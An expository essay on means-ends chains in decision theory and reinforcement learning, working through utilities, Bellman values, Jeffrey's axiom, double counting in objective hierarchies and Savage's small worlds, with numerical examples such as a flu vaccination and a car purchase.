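# Chains of means and ends in expected-utility theory and reinforcement learning

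## Means, ends and the two formal frameworks

A chain of means and ends is a series of things that someone wants, each because it leads to the next. Two mathematical frameworks deal with choices of this kind. Expected-utility theory is the standard account in philosophy and economics of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. Reinforcement learning is the study of how biological or artificial agents learn behavior from rewards.

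In the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (reproduced by Hume Texts Online), the philosopher David Hume traces a chain of means and ends by imagining a man questioned about his motives. Asked why he exercises, the man says he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no answer, because avoiding pain is "an ultimate end". Hume adds that the man may also want health because he needs it for his work, want the work for the money, and want the money for the pleasure it buys. The man then has at least two reasons for wanting health, so the chain branches. Hume was sure that such reasons cannot go on forever.

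A formal theory could represent a chain of this kind by assigning numbers to exercise, health and freedom from pain. It would then need to specify which numbers are derived from which.

### Utilities on outcomes

Expected-utility theory starts from the far end of the chain. An **outcome** is a possible result of acting, and in a fully specified decision problem it settles everything the agent cares about. A **utility** is a number for how strongly the agent wants an outcome. A probability, between 0 and 1, is a number for how likely the agent thinks an outcome is, given an action. The **expected utility** of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with the probabilities as weights:

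EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

An example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows why the clause about settling everything matters. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), he imagines wanting to give his sister penicillin to save her from pneumonia. He wants her alive for her own sake, but he would withhold the drug if her recovery would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. This condition does not make her survival a mere means. A complete outcome already includes everything that follows from her recovery, so it leads to nothing further. "She lives and the Earth survives" and "she lives and the Earth is gone" are therefore different outcomes, with different utilities.

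*Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) introduces expected-utility theory with the example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in has utility 20, applying and being turned down has utility −10 because the effort was wasted, and not applying has utility 0. The student thinks the chance of acceptance is 0.4.

EU(apply) = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2

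EU(don't apply) = 0

So the student applies. Suppose she then reads that competition is fiercer this year and lowers her estimate of her chance of admission to 0.3. The expected utility of applying becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, so she stays at home. She would be indifferent if the chance were exactly one third. The change in her belief reversed her preference between the two actions, even though she wants admission and dislikes wasted effort as much as before.

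Her preference for applying is an **instrumental preference** because it depends on a belief that applying will help bring about something else she wants. Her preference for getting in over being turned down is a **basic preference** within this problem, because here she holds it for its own sake. Presumably she also wants the degree for a career and the career for something further, but whoever writes down the outcomes decides where the chain stops. Other authors call basic preferences terminal, intrinsic or fundamental, and instrumental ones derived or extrinsic.

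Strohmaier and Messerli offer two tests for finding out which of a person's preferences rest on others. The first, roughly Hume's, is to press people to justify a preference, then to justify the justification, until they can only reply that they like one thing more than another. The second is to look at which mental states in fact determine which others. They assume that the two tests agree in a well-functioning mind, and they call this assumption optimistic. The tests can disagree when a person goes on wanting something long after the reason for it has gone, as happens in several of the cases below.

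Behaviour alone does not show whether a person values something as an end or as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

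The expected-utility formula also leaves out health, and this is the gap that matters for Hume's question. Exercise is an action and freedom from pain is (part of) an outcome, but health is neither. It is only implicit in the probability that connects them. Yudkowsky points out that this form of the theory has no instrumental values, since actions lead straight to outcomes with no events in between. Instrumental values reappear only when someone breaks the probabilities down into a network of causes, in which exercise tends to produce health, and health tends to prevent pain however one came by it. Health can then have a value of its own, derived from the pain it prevents. The flu-vaccination case is an example of that calculation.

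Leonard Savage's version of the theory separates acts from consequences. Richard Jeffrey's rival version has a single "desirability" function that assigns a number to any proposition, including "I exercise", "I am healthy" and "I am in pain". But as Strohmaier and Messerli note, Jeffrey's theory has no built-in distinction between fundamental and derived preferences. Savage's theory therefore leaves out the steps between acts and final consequences, while Jeffrey's includes them but doesn't represent which are wanted for the sake of others. This hardly matters for choosing an action, but it matters a great deal for explaining why someone wants health.

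### Rewards along the way

Reinforcement learning includes intermediate steps from the start, because it spreads the payoffs along the route. The usual model is a **Markov decision process**, which has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical **reward** and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant to the problem. Collins (2024), in the encyclopedia article *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rat's position in a maze as an example of a state.

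A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be random, as in Collins's example of a diner who goes to a favourite restaurant 90% of the time and tries others the remaining 10%.

The agent's objective is the long-run total of reward, and usually a later reward counts for less than an earlier one. The **discount factor**, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

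total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later. Discounting also keeps endless problems manageable, because a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 rather than to infinity. Some researchers drop the discount and maximise the average reward per step, as Marklund and colleagues do in the three-state problem discussed later.

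The **value function**, V, gives for each state the expected total of (discounted) reward from there on, under a given policy. It obeys the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over whatever is random in the policy or in the world. In words, the value of a state is what it yields now plus the discounted value of what follows. Value appears on both sides of the equation because the value of each state depends on the value of the next, which depends in turn on the one after that. There is one such equation for each state, and all of them are linear, as Sutton and Barto point out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. The value function is their unique solution.

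Hume's second chain fits this directly. Put four states in a row: health, work, money, pleasure. Let each lead to the next for certain, let pleasure yield a reward of 10 and then end the process, and let the other three yield nothing. (The numbers are invented.) With γ at 0.9, working backwards:

V(pleasure) = 10

V(money) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

V(work) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

V(health) = 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29

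Money, work and health all have value even though they yield no reward. The equation also allows links in the chain to be good or bad in themselves. If work is unpleasant and carries a reward of −1, its value falls to 7.1 and that of health to 6.39, so working is still worthwhile. If work is instead neutral but money buys pleasure only half the time, with no reward otherwise, the value of money drops to 4.5, and the values of work and health also halve. As with the university application, the agent's ultimate goal is the same, but a change in one probability changes the value of every means to it.

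The equation has a counterpart to Hume's claim that the questions must come to a stop. If every reward is zero and the states form a circle, so that each is a means to the next, then for any γ below 1 the only solution gives every state a value of zero. A loop of means with no end is therefore worthless. Without discounting (γ equal to 1), the states can all have a value of 7, or any other number, as long as they all have the same one, even though there is no reward for that value to come from. In the discounted model, then, all value traces back to rewards. This doesn't prove anything about people, who may well want money without ever asking what for.

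### Which word goes with which

The usual mapping between the two frameworks pairs reward with basic preference, and pairs the value function, which anticipates future reward, with instrumental preference. Marklund and colleagues draw the distinction this way, as does de Font-Reaulx (2025) in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. The discussion of the three-step route covers a philosophical objection to this mapping.

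V(s) includes the reward that the state itself yields, so only the second term of the Bellman equation is purely instrumental. In expected-utility theory, an outcome specifies everything the agent cares about, so the outcome of a Markov decision process is a whole history of states. The utility of an outcome therefore corresponds to the discounted sum of the rewards along one history, with each reward contributing to that utility, and expected utility corresponds to V at the starting state.

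The word "value" causes confusion because moral philosophers and decision theorists use it differently. When moral philosophers say that something has value, they often mean that it is good, whether or not anybody wants it. In decision theory, the word means value according to the agent, whatever the agent cares about. Economists mostly say "utility", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes how the meaning of that word changed from a quantity of pleasure that explained people's preferences to a number that theorists derive from preferences. Such a number can show that someone wants A more than B, but de Font-Reaulx objects that it cannot show that she wants A as a means to something else.

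In reinforcement learning, value is a forecast of future reward. Sutton and Barto call this "hedonism with foresight", although the reward need not be anything like pleasure. The forecast holds for one policy, so a change of plan can change the value of a state even if the rewards stay the same. People who write about AI use "terminal values" to mean basic preferences, which correspond to reward, not to the value function. "Utility" is also used inconsistently. De Font-Reaulx complains that researchers who try to infer people's goals from their behaviour treat a person's utility function as a reward function, when it is V that resembles utility. Collins explains that psychologists call money a "secondary reinforcer" because people have learned to associate it with things like food. The term makes money sound like a reward, although its worth comes from those other things. From here on, "value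 function" has its technical sense, and wants are called basic or instrumental preferences.

### Two ways to add a level

Suppose an agent wants to avoid pain, knows that health prevents it, and has to decide whether to exercise. Each time it decides, it can work out how exercise affects health, how health affects pain, and how bad the pain would be. Or it can calculate the value of health once, store it, and from then on look only for ways of being healthy. It then has a smaller problem to solve, which leaves out pain and treats health as an end.

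The argument for storing is that it reduces the computation needed for planning. An agent with five options at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ possible plans, nearly ten million. If it knows a good halfway point and treats reaching it as a goal, it can plan five steps to get there and then five more from there. Each half has 3,125 possible plans, so the agent has 6,250 to consider in total. The saving grows very fast as plans get longer, but it depends on knowing a halfway point worth reaching.

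The argument against storing instrumental values is that a stored value can remain after the reason for it no longer holds. A man who wants chocolate wants to drive to the supermarket, so he wants to get into his car. Yudkowsky observes that he would not rip off the door with a steam shovel to get in, because he wants to get in only so that he can drive, and removing the door this way would interfere with the drive. Yudkowsky advises treating instrumental value as a computational shortcut. Wherever the means doesn't lead to the end as it usually does, he recommends discarding the stored value and going back to expected utility.

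That is good advice, but to recompute, an agent needs to know what the means was for and how it leads to that end, and many agents keep no such record. Collins describes model-free learning methods, which keep only a "cached" value summarizing past experience and cannot easily adjust it quickly when the world changes. Model-based methods keep knowledge of the rewards and transitions themselves, and can use it to compute new values. For example, if two diners both rate a restaurant highly and the only bus there stops running, the one who remembers the route can see at once that going to the bus stop is pointless. The other, who has only a high value attached to "go to the bus stop", may have to wait there on several evenings before that value falls.

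The Bellman equation applies to both methods: an agent can solve it afresh from a model, or gradually learn and store its solution. The eight cases test both ways of adding a level in people, rats and computer programs.

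## A flu vaccination: computing one value from another

Miriam gets a flu shot. She wants to be vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu, and de Font-Reaulx's version of the story gives no further reason. Being vaccinated is valuable to her only because she believes it makes flu less likely.

Suppose an economist assigns a utility of 5 to being vaccinated and 20 to being free of flu. These numbers show that Miriam wants both, and that she wants to avoid the flu more. The same numbers would fit a woman who likes injections and has never connected them with flu. But if both women heard that this year's vaccine doesn't work, Miriam would cancel her appointment and the other woman would keep hers. De Font-Reaulx's objection to utilities is that a ranking can't show that someone wants one thing because of another.

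De Font-Reaulx asks how an observer, in particular an AI system, could learn what people value. People act on only a small part of what they care about, so the observer has to infer the rest, which he calls the value generalization problem. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this by assuming that the cousin wants to stay healthy and knows what scorpions do. Statistics from large populations can sometimes replace this kind of inference, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like. They are much less useful when a want depends on someone's personal circumstances, and useless for a new kind of catastrophe, because there are no earlier cases to count.

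In Miriam's case, we can infer the means from the end or the end from the means. An observer who sees her get the shot can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and therefore that she wants to avoid the flu. The observer can then predict things she has never done, such as moving away from a coughing stranger on a train. A program that learns a reward function from her choices and only marks "vaccinated" as rewarding cannot make this prediction.

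De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. His argument supports a weaker conclusion, because it shows how to derive values from basic ones but not that the basic ones are few. The scorpion prediction is easy because nearly everyone wants to be healthy. But his list of things people value includes fast cars, freedom of speech and the survival of the tiger, and some of these may well be ends that an observer would have to learn one at a time.

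Inferring an end from a means is also riskier than working down from an end to a means. Miriam may get the shot because her employer requires it or because she wants to protect an elderly father. De Font-Reaulx answers that the observer should use what it already knows about a person's beliefs and values, though this helps only when it has such knowledge. For example, if a man takes a can of anchovies from the shelf and the observer knows that he hates anchovies, he probably thought it was tuna.

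### The formula, and a value that doubles

De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value of any outcome, where "outcome" means any state of affairs, such as being vaccinated, and doesn't have to settle everything the agent cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + sum over x of Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the worth that o has for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o has a causal bearing on. The impact of o on x is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus the same thing if o doesn't happen:

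Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities of x and not x add up to 1, so this simplifies to a product:

Impact(o, x) = [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

The first bracket is how much o changes the chance of x, and the second is how much better x is than its absence. If Miriam is already immune, the first bracket is zero and the vaccination is worth nothing to her.

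De Font-Reaulx points out that the Bellman equation would treat the immune Miriam differently. The equation sets a state's value to the total value of what follows, so "vaccinated" would have the same high value whether or not she was immune, because either way she won't catch the flu. His V measures the difference that o makes, so it is a different quantity from the value function of reinforcement learning.

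The trouble starts when the chain gets longer. Let Miriam want to avoid the flu only because it hurts, and let freedom from pain be worth 10 and pain 0. She has a 0.95 chance of being free of pain if she doesn't have the flu, and 0.15 if she does. Her chance of escaping the flu is 0.9 with the vaccine and 0.6 without. (All these numbers are invented, and the shot affects pain only through the flu.) Ordinary expected utility gives:

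P(no pain | vaccinated) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87

P(no pain | not vaccinated) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.63

So the expected utility is 8.7 with the shot and 6.3 without it, and the shot is worth 2.4.

Now take the formula literally and work backwards from the end. "No flu" raises the chance of no pain by 0.8, so its value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The formula applies to "flu" as well, which lowers the chance of no pain by 0.8 and so has a value of −8. Then

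V(vaccinated) = (0.9 − 0.6) × [8 − (−8)] = 0.3 × 16 = 4.8

This is twice the right answer. The 8 is already a comparison between not having the flu and having it, and the −8 is the same comparison in reverse, so subtracting one from the other counts the difference twice. Similarly, if a brother is 20 centimetres taller than his sister, he is +20 relative to her and she is −20 relative to him, but their heights differ by 20 centimetres, not 40.

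Each further link doubles the value again. Suppose a reminder letter raises Miriam's chance of getting vaccinated from 0.3 to 0.5:

| | Expected utility if it happens | Expected utility if not | Difference | Formula taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| No flu | 9.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Vaccinated | 8.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Reminder letter | 7.5 | 7.02 | 0.48 | 1.92 |

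An error of this kind can change the recommendation for Miriam. If she hates needles and the shot itself has a value of −3, its overall value is −0.6 and she should stay at home. The literal formula gives 1.8, which implies that she should go to the clinic. The formula also favours means far from their ends over means close to them, because the distant ones have been doubled more often.

De Font-Reaulx calls this version of the formula simplified and refines it in two ways. The first replaces o with "do(o)", the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for intervening to make something happen. For example, a normal thermometer reading is good evidence that Miriam doesn't have the flu, so plain conditional probabilities would give the reading a high value. But if she holds the thermometer under a cold tap to get a normal reading, her chance of having the flu doesn't change. With do(o), the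 formula correctly gives the reading no value as a means. The second refinement replaces conditional probabilities with the probability that x would happen if o were to happen, again to ensure that the connection is causal.

Both refinements change the probabilities in the first bracket, but the doubling comes from the second bracket. In the flu example, only the shot links vaccination with flu, so the probabilities don't change and the answer is still 4.8. De Font-Reaulx's calculation for Miriam avoids the problem because his chain ends at the flu. The values of "flu" and "no flu" are then basic, and neither has already been subtracted from the other.

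The repair is easy. One way is to keep totals at every level, as in the first two columns of numbers in the table, and subtract only at the end. The other is to keep differences and use each of them once:

V(o) = r(o) − r(not o) + sum over x of [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × V(x)

The value of the shot is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, or 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 in full. In a simple chain, the value of a means is the value of the end multiplied by the factor for each link between them. If one factor is close to zero, everything before that link is nearly worthless.

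The sum must also stop at the next link. Vaccination also affects pain, through its effect on the flu. Someone who included both "no flu" and "no pain" among the x's would add another 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 and get 4.8 again, through a different mistake.

### Basic and derived desires

Richard Jeffrey's version of expected-utility theory arrives at 2.4 without any repair. Wolfgang Schwarz sets it out in his lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where a single rule does nearly all the work. If A and B cannot both be true, then

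U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A | A or B) + U(B) × P(B | A or B)

Schwarz illustrates this rule, which he calls Jeffrey's axiom, with a picnic that will be in either Alder Park or Buckeye Park. If the parks are equally convenient for you, hearing that the picnic will be in one or the other should please you exactly as much as hearing that it will be in Alder Park. If you like Alder Park better, the news is worth something between the two, and the more likely Alder Park is, the closer the value is to that of Alder Park. So the utilities of the different ways in which something can come true are averaged, weighted by their probabilities, rather than added.

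The probabilities in the rule are conditional on "A or B" because being unlikely doesn't make something bad. Suppose you are almost sure that the picnic will be in a third park. With unconditional probabilities, "Alder or Buckeye" would have a utility near zero, however nice the two parks are.

Miriam can be vaccinated and free of pain, or vaccinated and in pain. Weighting 10 and 0 by 0.87 and 0.13 gives 8.7. She can also divide the possibilities at the flu, and weight 9.5 and 1.5 by 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 8.7 again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, the parts in Jeffrey's equation don't have to be ultimate outcomes, and can themselves be uncertain prospects. ("No flu" is a prospect of this kind, since it is still a gamble on pain. The case of the car and the lease takes up what happens when such gambles go unnoticed.)

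Jeffrey's utilities all have the same zero, so they don't double. A common choice for the zero is a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "Miriam is vaccinated or she isn't". If Miriam thinks the two equally likely, this proposition has a utility of 7.5 on the scale used so far. Moving the zero there changes "no flu" to 2 and "flu" to −6, which are still 8 apart. Being vaccinated becomes 1.2 and not being vaccinated −1.2, still 2.4 apart. De Font-Reaulx's formula in effect sets the zero for each outcome at the absence of that outcome, and then subtracts values measured from different zeros.

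In Schwarz's terms Miriam's desire to be vaccinated is derived and her desire to be free of pain is basic. The distinction rescues a claim of Hume's that the axiom seems to threaten. Hume held that what we want is independent of what we believe, yet the axiom ties utilities to probabilities so closely that the one can be used to find the other:

P(A) = [U(A or not A) − U(not A)] / [U(A) − U(not A)]

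For the vaccination, this is (7.5 − 6.3) / (8.7 − 6.3) = 0.5, which is the probability Miriam assigns to being vaccinated. Schwarz answers that Hume was talking about basic desires.

To identify these among all the utilities, Schwarz starts from outcomes in the previous section's sense, which settle everything the agent cares about, and calls them **concerns**. If Miriam cares only about whether she is in pain, she has two concerns, being in pain and not being in pain. How she becomes free of pain doesn't matter to her. Her **intrinsic utility function** assigns numbers only to her concerns. Any intrinsic utility function can be combined with any set of beliefs, which is Hume's independence. Jeffrey's axiom then determines the utility of everything else from the two together.

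Things get more interesting when somebody has two basic desires. Schwarz imagines a person who wants to be free of pain and also wants other people's admiration. There are now four concerns, with these utilities:

| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| Free of pain | 5 | 0 |
| In pain | 1 | −5 |

Being in pain no longer determines everything the person cares about, so its utility depends on their beliefs. If they think there is a 10% chance of being admired when in pain, the utility of being in pain is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. If they think the chance is 90%, the utility is 0.4. If they are also sure that nobody admires people who are free of pain, being free of pain has a utility of 0, so on balance they would rather be in pain, even though their basic dislike of pain hasn't changed.

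These numbers are also a problem for r(o), because freedom from pain is worth 5 more than pain to somebody who isn't admired, but only 4 more to somebody who is. Adding one number for being free of pain to another for being admired therefore can't reproduce the table. De Font-Reaulx's formula would have to treat the four combinations as separate outcomes. The same difficulty arises among means. Adding up the impacts of o on several outcomes works only if the worth of each doesn't depend on whether the others happen.

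Schwarz adds that his distinction between basic and derived desires differs slightly from the usual one between intrinsic and instrumental desires. Take two of the concerns, "free of pain and admired" and "free of pain and not admired". The desire that one or the other be true is derived, since its utility is an average that depends on beliefs, but "one or the other" isn't a means to either of them. It also means the same as "free of pain", so even something the person wants for its own sake has a partly derived utility. Miriam's desire for a normal thermometer reading is also derived without being instrumental. Under Jeffrey's axiom, the reading has a high utility because it is good news, although it does nothing to keep her well.

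Arrows from one value to another in a diagram can therefore mean several things. An arrow from vaccination to health means that vaccination helps cause health. Other arrows may only connect a whole with its parts, or a sign with what it indicates.

### Adding means to ends

People who help companies and governments with large decisions often have to draw diagrams like this. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for engineers in the oil and gas industry, Ralph Keeney describes a planned pipeline. The company wants its workers to follow safety procedures because that helps to ensure good construction. Good construction leads to fewer accidents in operation, which means fewer deaths and less damage to the environment. Having fewer accidents also keeps the pipeline running, which holds down repair costs and brings in more revenue.

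Keeney calls lives, the environment, costs and revenue **fundamental objectives**, and the things that lead to them **means objectives**. He warns against scoring the two kinds together, because that would be double counting.

This could change a decision. Suppose a northern route costs $20 million more than a southern one and would have three fewer accidents over its lifetime. Each accident does $5 million of harm, counting deaths, spills, repairs and lost revenue at whatever price the company puts on them. The northern route then saves $15 million, which is less than its extra cost. But if the company's scoring sheet has a line for each kind of harm and another for "fewer accidents" at $5 million apiece, the company credits the northern route with $30 million and chooses it. Scoring only the harms or only the accidents would give $15 million.

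Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an online reference entry, pictures the world as a web of causes and effects. It makes the general point that adding up all the instrumental values on the web gives no meaningful total, because the same value may be counted several times. In the earlier chain of health, work, money and pleasure, the values were 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. They add up to 34.39, but the chain contained only one reward, of 10.

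Keeney's remedy is to keep means objectives and fundamental objectives in separate diagrams. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of his book *Value-Focused Thinking*, an analyst goes through a list of objectives and asks of each one, "Why is this objective important?", which is Hume's question again. An objective that matters because it promotes another is a means and goes into a means-ends network, while one that matters for its own sake is a candidate for the list of fundamental objectives.

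An objective can also be important because it is part of a broader one. Reducing children's deaths in car accidents, for example, is part of reducing all deaths in car accidents, not a means to it. Keeney puts such links in a separate hierarchy of fundamental objectives, which breaks a broad objective into its parts. The distinction is close to the one Schwarz makes about disjunctions. It also matters for the arithmetic, because a scoring sheet with lines for "children's deaths" and "all deaths" counts children's deaths twice, even though neither line is a means to the other.

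In practice, it is often hard to tell which objectives are means. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues re-examined a completed study of wastewater systems near Zurich that had 19 lowest-level objectives. When they drew a means-ends network for the study, three objectives looked like possible means: management quality, drain capacity, and the number of structural failures in the drains.

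Drain capacity shows the difficulty. When drains overflow in heavy rain, people can come into contact with untreated wastewater and get infections. Low infection rates were a separate objective, so the study may have counted these infections twice. But wastewater in the street is unpleasant even if nobody falls ill, and if no other objective covers this, dropping drain capacity would leave it out. An objective may also be a measurable stand-in for something engineers can't measure. Marttunen and colleagues raise all these possibilities but don't settle which apply to the three objectives. When they removed six objectives from the study, the best option changed for only one of the ten stakeholders. But only one of the six (management quality) was a suspected means, so the test is weak evidence of how much harm double counting did.

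Statistics alone also can't show which objectives are means to others. Marttunen and colleagues note that if the options that do well on one objective also do well on another, one objective may be a means to the other, as when reducing the phosphorus flowing into a lake prevents the overgrowth of algae. In the Zurich study, the scores for drain capacity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the scores for how little space householders would have to give up for equipment, but neither brings about the other. The designers had built the options from packages of measures, so some options did well or badly on many objectives at once.

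### What the explicit chain adds

De Font-Reaulx's claim that utilities leave something out has a good reply. On Schwarz's account, the intrinsic utility function and the agent's beliefs already fix the utility of every other proposition that the agent considers possible. Miriam's utilities of 10 for no pain and 0 for pain, together with her probabilities, imply 9.5 for "no flu" and 8.7 for "vaccinated". Writing these numbers down separately is unnecessary and creates a risk of adding them up.

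Utilities can show that something is a mere means if they are assigned to combinations. For Miriam, "vaccinated and free of pain" and "unvaccinated and free of pain" are both worth 10, because vaccination makes no difference to her once it is settled whether she will be in pain. For the woman who likes injections, the combination with the vaccination is worth more. So de Font-Reaulx is right about a list that has one number for being vaccinated and another for being free of flu, but wrong if he means that no utility function could distinguish the two cases. He himself says that Jeffrey's theory can represent Miriam's case.

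The reply assumes that someone knows both the utilities and the beliefs. An observer who knows only a person's preferences may not be able to work them out. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences satisfying the axioms of Jeffrey's theory always fit some pair of probabilities and utilities, but there may be more than one such pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences and disagree even about which of two events is more likely. An observer who also has a model of how Miriam thinks the world works has more information.

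Probabilities also leave out the direction of causes. A table of how often flu and a high temperature reading occur together is the same whichever causes the other. A causal network includes an arrow from the flu to the thermometer, and Miriam can see from it that lowering the reading with cold water won't cure flu. One could count her beliefs about causes as beliefs like any others, and then the reply is right after all that every number follows from what she ultimately wants and what she believes. In that case, the explicit chain is a convenient way of writing down the beliefs that matter.

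Some philosophers think the missing "because" has more to do with properties than with consequences. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013), a person's preferences depend on the reasons that motivate her and on how she weighs different combinations of them. Discussing Dietrich and List's work, Schwarz gives the example of someone who might choose coffee for the taste or for the caffeine. He points out that decision analysts already have a standard model for this, multi-attribute utility theory, which describes each option by its relevant properties.

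Such a list gives reasons but doesn't separate means from ends. A drinker may want the taste for itself and the caffeine in order to stay awake. An analyst who lists both "contains caffeine" and "stays awake" is double counting again.

Keeney values the chain mainly because it helps people think of things to do. In his example, the US Environmental Protection Agency is dealing with carbon monoxide. It could aim to reduce emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it, or the harm to their health. Each of these is a means to the next, and what counts as the end depends on how broadly the agency frames its decision. An agency that aims to protect health can still cut emissions, but it has other options too. Similarly, Miriam has only one way to get vaccinated, more ways to avoid the flu, and still more ways to avoid pain.

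Keeney also reports research in which people facing important decisions typically listed only about half of the values that mattered to them, and the values they missed were as important as those they listed. The formal reply assumes that the utilities of the ends have all been specified. Asking "why?" at each step is one way to find missing ends.

A chain also separates Miriam's wants from her mistaken beliefs. Suppose she wrongly believes that the vaccine does nothing, so that her chance of escaping the flu is 0.6 either way. Given her beliefs, the shot has a value of 0. Her doctor, who knows that the chance with the vaccine is 0.9, can use that number in the same chain, leave Miriam's wants unchanged, and get 2.4. If the doctor knew only that Miriam valued the shot at 0, the doctor couldn't tell whether she was misinformed or didn't mind having the flu. De Font-Reaulx discusses a similar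 case, in which a smoker believes that smoking hardly affects his health and would quit if he knew better. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI that has learned the smoker's values should help him smoke.

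## A car and a lease: outcomes that are themselves gambles

Miriam's chain stopped at freedom from pain, as if nothing further depended on it. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, doubted that anyone ever reaches such a stopping point. He describes a man, Jones, who can buy either a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep his money and do without a car.

Owning the convertible is a gamble on what will happen to Jones while he owns it, although the simplest analysis treats it and the other two outcomes as sure enjoyments. The convertible is fragile, which is worth accepting only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for, somewhere warm and scenic. He wouldn't buy either car if he expected an illness in the family to leave him short of money. If he feared high inflation, he would be glad to have put his money into almost anything durable.

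### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage calls a simplified decision problem a **small world** and the fully detailed one the **grand world**. In the grand world, a person makes a single decision, how to live, taking every contingency into account. Savage admits he talks about it "tongue in cheek", but he needs it to describe what people do when they isolate a small part of their lives and decide about that part alone.

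Each state of a small world lumps together many states of the grand world. A consequence in the small world, such as owning the convertible, is an act in the grand world, because its results depend on which of those grand-world states is the true one. The consequence's utility in the small world is the expected utility of that act.

Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, illustrates this with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is deciding what to do with a sixth. "A six-egg omelette" seems like a final result until the cook realises that his guest can taste whether eggs are more than 36 hours old, which makes the omelette a gamble on the freshness of the eggs.

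Suppose the convertible is worth 12 to Jones with the holiday and 4 without it (the numbers are invented). The sedan is worth 7 either way, having no car is worth 0, and the holiday has a probability of 0.5. The convertible is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, and Jones can compare this value with the other two without considering the holiday again. He should buy the convertible because its value is the highest.

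The 8 can mislead him if he later uses it in a bet. Suppose his firm has an even chance of winning a contract, and the holiday has a chance of 0.8 if it wins and 0.2 if it loses. Then the worth of the convertible depends on the contract:

| | Contract won | Contract lost | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 10.4 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Sedan | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| No car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ticket that awards a convertible if the firm wins the contract is worth 0.5 × 10.4 = 5.2 to Jones. A ticket that awards one if the firm loses is worth 2.8. Someone who valued the convertible at 8 whether the firm won or lost would value both tickets at 4.

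Savage's condition for the small world to agree with the grand one rules out cases like this. Take any two small-world consequences f and g, and any small-world event B that has some chance of happening. Learning that B has happened must not change the expected difference in worth between them:

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

The difference between the convertible and no car is 8 overall but 10.4 if the firm wins, so the condition fails. Savage uses the term **microcosm** for a small world that agrees fully with the grand world.

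Even when the condition fails, Jones's bets can satisfy all of Savage's axioms if convertibles are the only prizes. An observer inferring his probabilities from those bets will conclude that he gives the contract a chance of 5.2/8 = 0.65, when he actually gives it 0.5. Savage calls such a small world a pseudo-microcosm, and he found it "somewhat surprising" that its utilities are always right even though its probabilities may be wrong. In Jones's case, a second kind of prize would expose the error. A ticket for a sedan is worth 3.5 to him whichever result it depends on, so bets with sedans as prizes imply the correct probability of 0.5.

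Savage was most confident about the condition in an ordinary lottery, because the numbers on the tickets don't affect anything else in the winner's life. He found no general test that avoided taking the grand world "much too seriously". Drechsler reports that the statistician Glenn Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction". Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986) treats small worlds as frameworks that people construct. In his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy between someone's problem and a gambler's in a game of pure chance, and the analogy may be poor.

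Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory where people can't look before they leap, as Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Jones can look ahead as far as a holiday and a contract, but he can't examine everything that might happen to a car owner.

### Utility and expected utility as types

On Eliezer Yudkowsky's account, the convertible should not have a utility. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, he treats utility and expected utility as different types, even though both are real numbers, like integers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts one into the other. Outcomes have utilities, and actions have expected utilities.

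The man who wanted to drive to the supermarket for chocolate has just put his car keys in his pocket when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. He takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza.

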